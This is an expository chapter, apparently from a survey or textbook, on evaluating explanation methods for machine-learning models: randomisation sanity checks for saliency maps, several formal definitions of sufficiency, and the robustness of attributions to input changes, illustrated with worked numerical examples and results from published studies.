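Unlike removal tests, which alter the input, randomisation tests alter the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests and motivated them by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in an image. An edge detector involves no trained model, yet the edges it marks often fall on the object that a classifier has named, so a viewer could easily accept them as an explanation.

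### The argument

The reasoning behind the tests has four steps:

1. A model's weights hold what it learned in training, including the relationship between images and labels.
2. An explanation can help with a task such as debugging only if it depends on what the model learned.
3. An explanation that depends on this should change substantially when random weights replace the learned ones, or when the model learns from random labels.
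4. A method whose explanations barely change is therefore unsuitable for such tasks.

The gradient of a linear model s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. It is less clear how much change to expect in a deep network. Most of the later criticism concerns step 3.

### Randomising the weights

Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down towards the input. At each step, the evaluator replaces the weights of one more layer with random numbers, produces a new explanation map for the same image and compares it with the original map. In another version, the evaluator randomises only one layer and leaves the others as trained. Adebayo and colleagues ran both tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 blocks, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

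They compared maps using four similarity scores, each of which is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two were Spearman correlations, which compare how the maps rank the pixels; one uses the signs of the attributions and the other ignores them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the maps, and the HOG score compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the scores, they compared real maps with pure noise, and every score was within 0.005 of zero.

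Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies them by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, using a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights.

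However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on which similarity score is used. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 changed about as little after randomisation as those of the two methods that failed.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were random, and the correlation without signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs fell to about zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the input. A linear model with four features and a zero baseline shows the effect:

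| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Trained weights | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Random weights | 1 | −2 | −3 | 4 |
| Attribution, trained | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Attribution, random | 0 | −2 | −15 | 80 |

The random weights are in the opposite order to the trained ones by size, yet both attributions rank the features identically by absolute value because the input varies more than the weights do. When the signs are kept, the Spearman correlation is only 0.2. Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that the signs are meaningful in integrated gradients, and that the method passes the test if the evaluator keeps them. This is a fair defence of the numerical attributions, but it doesn't help a user who looks at a heatmap without signs.

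### Randomising the labels

In the other test, the evaluator shuffles the training labels, so that an image's label is unrelated to its content, and trains a new model on them. Large networks can memorise such labels. Adebayo and colleagues' networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The evaluator then compares this model's explanations with those of a model trained on the true labels. If a method explains CT scans the same way when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

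Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients maps again kept the shape of the input, although their signs changed. The test needs an extra training run, but it compares two networks that have both fitted their training data, whereas randomising the weights produces a network that nobody would use.

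### The choice of task

The correct saliency map can sometimes be the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it, since the background is blank. Similar maps would then not be evidence for or against the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

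In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the model learns and which images the evaluator uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks. If Φ(x, M) is the map for image x and model M, the effect of training is

Λ(x) = Σ_t [ Φ(x, M_t) − Φ(x, M′) ] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where M_t is a model trained on task t and M′ is a random one. Using only the standard task gives the original test.

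They then designed tasks for which they knew what the map should highlight. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the added shape. A third paired two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On all three, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, and on the tasks with two objects it highlighted the relevant one.

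Their evidence is mostly example maps, without similarity scores, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether. On ordinary photographs, the method may still give nearly identical maps for a working model and a broken one, so users can't rely on it there to tell them apart.

### Noise and the order of randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between tests. Guided Backpropagation does poorly when the evaluator randomises weights, but it clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers replaced the highest-ranked patches of an image with blurred copies. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, also clearly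 beat those two methods on the patch test. Removal tests have their own faults, so the conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues found two reasons to doubt the randomisation test.

One is that it rewards noise. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random numbers each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks behave partly like noise, so they do well for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Spearman correlation has the same weakness.

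The other problem is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no classifier built on them can, and a faithful explanation should give the grass no importance before or after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. If one group of units has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, and the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the first group still makes the larger contribution, ignoring sign, about 94% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly alter the output.

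Binder and colleagues accept that a change in the model's behaviour should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but that it shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-18, in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Randomising a single layer at either end reduced accuracy to chance. The maps changed more when randomisation started at the input, even for Guided Backpropagation, which had looked almost unaffected in the usual order. However, the ranking of the methods shifted only slightly, so reversing the order doesn't completely fix the test.

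They proposed two new versions of the test. The smooth version averages the explanations of 50 noisy copies of the input, for both the original and the randomised model, and compares the two averages. This removes much of the noise that had improved the gradient methods' scores. Their maps before and after randomisation now looked more similar, while the result for Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The correction is modest, and averaging also makes the plain gradient harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad, which itself averages over noisy copies of the input.

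The efficient version drops similarity scores. It randomises the whole model at once and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes:

q = [ ξ(ê) − ξ(e) ] / ξ(e), with ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here e and ê are the explanations before and after randomisation, and pᵢ is the share of attribution values that fall in bin i of a histogram. Suppose the values of an eight-pixel map fall equally into two bins before randomisation and four bins after. The entropy ξ rises from log 2 to log 4, so q = 1. Random attributions have about the same entropy before and after, so they score near zero.

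This version changed the rankings considerably, placing Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random attributions scored lower than under the original test, though LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still scored slightly below them in some settings. No method was best in every setting. Every method's attributions changed to some degree, so all the methods passed if the test was treated as yes-or-no.

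The efficient version can miss changes in an explanation because its histogram discards the position of each value. If randomisation moved every attribution to a different pixel, the explanation would change completely but q would be 0. The test therefore checks whether explanations become more disordered, but the original argument requires only that they change.

### How researchers have used the test since

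The original test remains common in 2026, and its result still depends on which similarity score is used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared the SplitLRP maps from before and after. The HOG score was about 0.99 and the Spearman correlation about 1.00, which suggests a clear failure, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar split for a vision transformer with a built-in explanation. The maps from before and after full randomisation still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, against 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor choice for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 although they rank the two patches in opposite orders.

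Some researchers have adjusted the procedure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) left out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but kept a Spearman correlation, which noise can also lower. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten randomly chosen layers and measured change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map whose signs all flip counts as unchanged.

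*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applied integrated gradients to a weather model, used a more careful design. It compared the trained model's explanations with those from models with five sets of random weights, and with the input itself. As controls, it also compared the random models' explanations with one another and with the input. The comparisons with the input matter for a method that multiplies by the input, because its explanations may largely copy the data.

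Researchers also use random networks as controls when studying the internal workings of language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. In many settings, common quality scores were similar whether the language model was trained or random. *SAEBench* (2025) found that most measures based on labelled data distinguished trained models from random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal statistical test of this comparison, with the random network as the null hypothesis, but calls this "a low bar".

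### Why passing does not establish faithfulness

If a method passes on signed Spearman correlation, a version with all its attributions multiplied by −1 passes with the same score, because the correlation between the maps from the trained and randomised models does not change. The reversed method ranks the features in the opposite order, so at most one of the two rankings can be right.

A method can also pass almost automatically. Møller and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.051 for Ra-NEM, their method that trains a second network to rank pixels, and took this as evidence that it hadn't learned a shortcut such as outlining the object. But the second network works from the first network's internal signals, so scrambling them would probably change the map whether or not the original ranking was accurate. All nine methods in their comparison averaged between −0.222 and 0.186, so the test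 did little to distinguish them.

Failing a randomisation test is more informative than passing one, provided that a correct explanation would have changed. When randomisation alters how the model uses its features, a faithful explanation must change too, so one that stays the same is not faithful. The maps for a trained and a random network need not always differ, however, as the digit images show.

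Sometimes an explanation should stay the same when the weights change. Dembinsky and colleagues group the randomisation test with a complementary one by Kindermans and colleagues, which shifts the input and adjusts the model so that its behaviour is unchanged. For example, the model s = 2x gives a score of 2 at x = 1. If 10 is added to all the data and the model becomes s = 2x − 20, the score at x = 11 is still 2. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but the integrated gradients attribution with a zero baseline rises from 2 to 22 unless the user also adds 10 to the baseline.

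## Sufficiency and its technical meanings

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the explanation names two features, income and missed payments. Calling these features sufficient means that they were enough for the rejection without the rest of the application. Researchers have made "without the rest" precise in three different ways:

- Kept-alone sufficiency: the model gives about the same score when the evaluator keeps the named features and removes everything else.
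- Shared-prediction sufficiency: other inputs to which the same explanation applies get the same prediction.
- Logical sufficiency: the model makes the same decision whatever values the other features take.

An explanation can meet one of these definitions and fail another.

### Keeping only the named features

The usual formula for kept-alone sufficiency comes from *ERASER*, where DeYoung and colleagues paired it with comprehensiveness, the fall in score after removing the named features. For a set R of named features,

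SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Lower values are better. A value of 0 means that the model gives the same score from the named features alone, and a negative value means that the score rose once the rest was removed. If an explanation assigns a number to every word, DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-ranked words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or average the results over several cut-offs.

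An insertion curve removes the need to choose a cut-off. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced it together with the deletion area. The evaluator starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the pixels from highest ranked to lowest, and records the score at each step. A larger area under the curve is better, because the score should recover early.

PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, uses the same formula as PGI but leaves the k top-ranked features unchanged and adds the noise to all the others. Lower scores are better. Because the other features are altered rather than removed, PGU shows how much their exact values matter, but not whether the model could make the same prediction without them.

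The table shows all three measures for the four-feature model that Shanklin and colleagues built, which has a full score of 20. The insertion column gives the average score after each restoration, starting from a baseline of zeros. Noise can only change a binary feature by switching its value, so in the PGU column each of the two lower-ranked features has an even chance of dropping to 0.

| Attribution | Top two features | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
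|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 19 | 10 | 5.5 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 10.75 | 7.25 |

Of these pairs, features 2 and 3 do best on sufficiency, but keeping only those two still loses 13 of the 20 points. PGU ranks features 1 and 2 first, although they rank last on sufficiency. Removing feature 3 alone loses 2 points, removing feature 4 alone loses 1, and removing both loses 19. Sufficiency counts only the loss from removing both, whereas PGU averages it with the losses from removing neither feature or just one, which gives (0 + 1 + 2 + 19) / 4 = 5.5.

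DeYoung and colleagues computed sufficiency for three ways of ranking words and for a random ranking on seven language tasks. One of the three, attention, ranks words by the weights the model uses to combine them.

| Task | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 |
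| Movie reviews | 0.330 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.487 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 |

LIME beat the random ranking on all seven tasks and had the best result on six. It had an advantage because it fits its weights to copies of the text with words missing, which is close to what the test does. Attention was no better than random on four tasks, and the gradient was worse than random on three.

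The random column is a baseline for the others. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, keeping only randomly chosen words barely changed the model's predictions, so a sufficiency near 0 on those tasks does not show that an explanation is good. The models for both tasks were also weak, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.429 and 0.471, and may have made little use of the text.

A model's default answer can also make an explanation look sufficient. If a classifier gives an empty review a 95% chance of being negative, almost any few words from a negative review will look sufficient. Inputs that keep only the selected features are also further from the training data than most inputs in a deletion test, since a review cut to its top 5% of words barely resembles a full review.

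One remedy is to average the model's score over realistic inputs that share the kept values, instead of inserting a baseline. Sarpong and Commey call this average the conditional value, E[s(X) | X_S = x_S], where S is the set of kept features. It avoids unrealistic inputs but can make features that the model doesn't use look sufficient. Suppose the model is s = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. At the input (1, 1), keeping only feature 2 and setting feature 1 to zero gives a score of 0, so feature 2 is insufficient. The conditional value is 1, because every realistic input with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so by this measure feature 2 looks perfectly sufficient.

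Some models are sufficient by design. One network selects a snippet of text, and another makes the prediction from the snippet alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as inherently faithful, because it is certain which words the predicting network used. That is true of the predicting network, but the selecting network processes the whole text and could encode its answer in the choice of snippet, for instance by picking a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. The snippet would then be sufficient for the prediction without explaining it.

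### Inputs that share an explanation

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid altered inputs altogether and compare predictions across real ones. They treat an explanation e(x) as a property that an input can have, such as "contains a zebra", and define two measures:

consistency(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ )

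Here f is the predicted class and x′ is another input drawn from the data the model will be used on. Suppose the model labels a picture "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. A second picture also contains a zebra, but its explanation is that it contains a baobab tree. The second picture is included when measuring sufficiency, because the zebra explanation applies to it, but not when measuring consistency, because it received a different explanation. (Consistency in this sense is unrelated to repeatability.) Averaging either measure over many inputs gives a figure for the whole method.

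Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, measures sufficiency in this sense under the name precision. An anchor is a rule that covers the input being explained, and its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as that input.

Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with one record from Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Anchors, set to require a precision of 0.95, returned a rule with limits on education, capital gains and a survey-weighting variable. In the test data, 53 records received exactly this rule as their explanation, and all had the same prediction, so consistency was 1. The rule applied to 1,690 records, of which 1,655 had that prediction, so sufficiency was 0.98. With the required precision lowered to 0.5, Anchors returned a broader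 rule that applied to 7,438 records and had a sufficiency of 0.95.

To estimate either measure for a whole method, the evaluator takes a sample of n inputs and their explanations and computes

M = (1/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

For sufficiency, Nᵢ is the number of sampled inputs to which the explanation of input i applies, and Aᵢ is the number of those with the same prediction as i. For consistency, Nᵢ is the number of sampled inputs that received the same explanation as i. Subtracting 1 excludes input i itself. If Nᵢ is 1, there is no other input to compare with i, and the term counts as 0.

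The estimate therefore works only when explanations recur. Dasgupta and colleagues tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews and a linear model. Estimated sufficiency was 0.71 for highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model, 0.61 for Anchors, and 0.48 for highlighting the first word of the review. Highlighting every word scored 0.0 because no two reviews were identical, even though its true sufficiency is 1.

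More data improves the estimate if the number of possible explanations is limited. When decision trees served as their own explanations, the true value was 1. A few samples were enough for a tree with 64 leaves, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach even 0.9. If explanations never recur, no estimator can work, because Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two methods can give identical explanations on every finite sample while one has a true value of 1 and the other 0.5.

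Numerical attributions have this problem because their values almost never repeat exactly. In theory, SHAP is perfectly consistent, because completeness means that identical attributions imply identical scores, but its estimated consistency on six datasets was between 0 and 0.03. Rounding the values raised it to 0.95 on Adult but only to 0.05 on Avila, a dataset of medieval handwriting. Keeping only the signs raised it to 0.71 on Avila. These higher figures apply to the simplified explanations and depend heavily on how the evaluator simplifies.

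Perfect consistency is also weak evidence that an attribution identifies the right features. A method that always assigned the entire score difference to feature 1 would be perfectly consistent, because any two inputs with the same attribution would have the same score.

Results also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult dataset into two groups with different shares of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors was the most consistent in one group (0.934) and SHAP was the most consistent in the other (0.885). A bank would have to repeat the evaluation if its applicants changed.

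### Features that fix the decision

Logical sufficiency requires a guarantee over every possible input. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason as a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, with no smaller part of the set giving the same guarantee. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations or PI-explanations, short for "prime implicant" explanations. An implicant is a combination of feature values that guarantees an output, and it is prime if dropping any value breaks the guarantee.

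Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a college that admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of three conditions: they have applied before, have a high grade average, or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. The two sufficient reasons for his admission are "passed the exam and applied before" and "passed the exam and has work experience". Susan passed the exam and has high grades but meets neither of the other conditions, so her only sufficient reason is "passed the exam and has high grades".

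To apply the definition to the four-feature model, the score has to become a decision. Suppose the model approves any input that scores at least 18. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the worst case for any set is that all the other features are absent. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it scores at least 18 by itself. The sets of three score as follows:

| Features kept | Score | Sufficient at 18? |
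|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 | Yes |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 | No |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 | No |

No pair is sufficient. The pair {1, 2} scores 1, and every other pair scores at most 17 because it lies inside one of the two insufficient sets. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. With a threshold of 19, only {1, 2, 3} remains, and with a threshold of 20, the only sufficient reason is the whole input.

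A logical guarantee over all inputs implies part of what the other definitions require. If no values of the other features can change the decision, replacing them with a baseline can't change it, and every input with the same named values gets the same decision. But the predicted class's probability can still fall. If it drops from 0.99 to 0.60 and the predicted class stays the same, the explanation can satisfy the logical definition and have an *ERASER* sufficiency of 0.39.

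Words that are enough to produce a prediction on their own are not always logically sufficient for it. A sentiment model may predict "positive" from the word "superb" alone, but the prediction may change if "not" comes before it. Very few short sets of words would be logically sufficient over all possible texts.

Two well-known methods therefore use weaker definitions of sufficiency. Anchors requires only that the decision hold with high probability over some distribution of inputs. Sufficient input subsets (SIS), which Carter and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a kept-alone test to find a small set of features that keeps the score above a threshold when the rest are masked. In the four-feature model, the same sets satisfy both SIS and the logical definition because masking is already the worst case, but the two can disagree in the "not superb" example.

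The logical definition can also be too strict because it covers every possible input, including combinations that never occur, such as an 18-year-old applicant with 20 years of work experience. If only such a combination would reverse the decision, the sufficient reason must include an extra feature to rule it out, which makes the explanation longer for no practical benefit.

### The whole input, redundant features and necessity

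The whole input is sufficient under all three definitions. Its *ERASER* sufficiency is 0, its true shared-prediction sufficiency is 1 for any deterministic model, and it determines the decision because no features are left to vary. A measure of sufficiency therefore needs a limit on the size of the feature set. DeYoung and colleagues fix the number of words, while Darwiche and Hirth require that no feature in the set be redundant.

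When features are redundant, a prediction can have more than one sufficient reason. In the film review where either "superb" or "excellent" is enough, an explanation that names only "superb" gets a perfect score on a kept-alone test but not on the removal tests. However, a user who sees only that word may wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on it. The number of sufficient reasons can also be large. A model that approves any applicant who meets at least five of ten conditions has 252 minimal sufficient reasons for an applicant who meets all ten, and many pairs of them have no condition in common.

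Darwiche and Hirth propose the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or". Greg's complete reason is "passed the exam, and either applied before or has work experience". A complete reason shows the alternatives, but for a complicated model it may be too long to read.

They define a feature value as necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason. Passing the exam is necessary for Greg's admission, but having applied before is not. In the four-feature model with a threshold of 18, features 1 and 2 are necessary. They also have the worst *ERASER* sufficiency of any pair in the earlier table, which is possible because necessary features may not be enough to produce the decision on their own.

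A feature can be necessary for a model's output without being sufficient, and vice versa. If a model approves only when both x₁ and x₂ are 1, then at the input (1, 1) each feature is necessary for approval but not sufficient. If the model instead approves when at least one of them is 1, each is sufficient at that input but not necessary.

Changing one necessary value of a yes-or-no feature always reverses the decision, but changing two may not. Darwiche and Hirth give a classifier that says yes when Z is true and X and Y are either both true or both false. If all three are true, each is necessary. Changing X alone turns the answer to no, but changing both X and Y leaves it at yes, now because both are false.

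Features can also be necessary as a group. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes a rejected college applicant with two sufficient reasons for the rejection: a failed interview with a failed essay, and a failed interview with a low test score and medium grades. The necessary reasons are the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each sufficient reason. These are the interview alone, the essay with the test score, and the essay with the grades. If the applicant had done better on the essay and the test, for example, neither sufficient reason would still apply. By the same definition, the necessary reasons in the four-feature model are {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. Removing one feature at a time can miss {3, 4}, because the model still approves without feature 3 or without feature 4.

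### Proofs for neural networks

Nobody can check every input to a neural network one by one, but a verification program can sometimes prove that no input in a given region changes the predicted class. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use such programs to find provably sufficient explanations of image classifiers. They limit the other features to a region around the original input. A set S is sufficient if

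f(x_S ; x̃_rest) = f(x) for every x̃ within distance ε of x

where x_S holds the original values of the features in S and x̃_rest holds altered values of the others. This guarantee is narrower than Darwiche and Hirth's, and it depends on ε. With ε = 0 nothing can change, so the empty set is sufficient. A set that passes for small changes in brightness may still fail a kept-alone test, in which the other pixels turn black.

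Their paper uses a toy network to show how a proof works. The network predicts class 2 for the input (0, 1, 1). Features 2 and 3 are held at 1 while feature 1 ranges from 0 to 1. Carrying this range through the weights shows that the output for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the output for class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the prediction can't change, and features 2 and 3 are sufficient. This set is not minimal, because similar bounds show that feature 3 is sufficient by itself.

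A standard search for a minimal set starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping a feature free only if the verifier can still prove that the prediction holds. Bassan and colleagues speed this up by running the proofs on a smaller network whose output ranges enclose those of the original.

They also checked how often Anchors and SIS produced explanations that were sufficient in this sense, using 100 images from each of three datasets.

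| Dataset | Anchors | SIS | Verified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25% | 22% | 100% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17% | 6% | 100% |

The verified search reaches 100% by construction. The figures for Anchors and SIS show that their explanations aren't guarantees, but they don't show that the explanations usually fail. A single altered image in the region, however unlikely, is enough to fail this test, while Anchors is designed only for high probability and SIS only for a high score under masking.

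The guarantee also requires large explanations. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, the verified explanations of handwritten digits contained 204 of 784 pixels on average. The older search, which did not use the smaller networks, averaged 409 pixels with the same limit.

The search finds a set from which no feature can be dropped, but another sufficient set may be much smaller. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, find the smallest possible set for one kind of network. Doing so is generally infeasible for ordinary neural networks. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

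s(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

Because the contributions add up, so do the worst cases. Suppose the score is 10, the model predicts "yes" for any score of at least 0, and changes to features 1 to 4 can lower the score by at most 7, 5, 3 and 2. The ordinary search, working in numerical order, frees feature 1. It can't also free feature 2, because the score could then fall by 12. It frees feature 3, for a total possible fall of 10, and can't free feature 4. The explanation is {2, 4}, and neither feature can be removed from it. But freeing features 2, 3 and 4 can also lower the score by at most 10, so feature 1 alone is sufficient. The 2026 algorithm finds this smaller set by ranking the features by how much they can lower the score and fixing those with the largest effect first.

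Users often interpret additive models by plotting each feature's contribution at sampled points, which can make a set of features look sufficient when it isn't. Bassan and colleagues give a case in which every sampled contribution from the other features is positive, so fixing feature 1 appears to guarantee a positive prediction. But between two sampled points, the curve for feature 2 dips far enough to reverse the prediction. A verifier bounds the whole curve, including the dip. The method doesn't extend to models in which features interact, such as the four-feature model.

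## Robustness to changes in the input, the run and the method

A proof of sufficiency guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same under certain changes to the input, but the explanation can still change. Researchers use "robustness" and "stability" for three different properties: how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, how little it changes between runs of the same method, and how closely different methods agree when explaining the same prediction.

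A method can have one of these properties without the others. The gradient of a fixed network is repeatable because computing it involves no random numbers, but it can change sharply between two nearly identical images.

### Measures of robustness to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the first formal measure. It compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input, and takes the largest ratio within a small neighbourhood:

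L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x

The bars denote a vector's ordinary length. This quantity estimates the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function changes near a point. Lower values mean more robust explanations, but no particular value is ideal. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods. They compare each input with other real examples within distance ε when features are categories, because categories can't change by tiny amounts.

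The ratio can grow without limit. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. The gradient of such a network jumps from one value to another, and two inputs on either side of a jump can be as close as one likes. Yeh and colleagues therefore drop the division and measure only the largest change in the explanation:

SENS_MAX(x) = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ within distance r of x

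This is called max-sensitivity. It stays finite as long as the attributions do, and an evaluator can estimate it by sampling inputs near x. Like the Lipschitz estimate, it depends on the scale of the attributions, so doubling every attribution doubles it.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes, so that methods with different units can be compared. They also object that earlier measures assume the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. If its behaviour changes, they argue, the explanation should change too. Their measures share one form:

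max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(D, ε_min)

The first division is done feature by feature, x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and ε_min is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The three measures differ in D:

- Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the model's internal activations.
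- Relative output stability uses the change in the model's raw output scores.

Despite the names, higher values mean less stable explanations. Percentages also exaggerate changes in unimportant features. An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has changed by 900%, even if the rise is tiny compared with another feature's attribution of 5.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the measures to six methods and a random control, using data on loans, bail decisions and incomes. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures, 12.7% better than the others on average. This is unsurprising, since SmoothGrad averages over nearby inputs.

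### Tests of common methods

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods: LIME, SHAP, saliency, integrated gradients, occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and the gradient multiplied by the input. They used a search program to look for the worst input within a radius ε of 0.1. The program could call each method up to 200 times per input, or 40 times for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

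Most of the methods were not robust, and LIME and SHAP were generally less robust than the gradient-based methods. The smaller budget can't explain this, since a shorter search is less likely to find a bad case. But LIME gives slightly different results on every run, and those differences don't shrink as x′ approaches x, so dividing them by a very small distance can produce a huge ratio even if LIME's average explanation hardly changes. Some of the instability on tabular data may also have come from the models, which were mostly random forests, because their scores jump whenever an input crosses a split in one of the trees.

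Their most striking example is a photograph that a ResNet classified as a bull mastiff. The search found a copy that looks almost the same to a person. The bull mastiff probability fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed greatly. The search took too much computation to repeat on many photographs, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Images altered to change the explanation

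An attacker can also search for such inputs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. One attack reduced the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the centre of the heatmap, and a third moved importance to a chosen region. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the heatmaps shifted from the truck to a cloud above it.

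They also added random noise as a control, changing each pixel by 8 brightness levels. On 512 ImageNet images, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after the noise overlapped by less than 30% on average. This held for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input. Deliberate attacks reduced the overlap much further.

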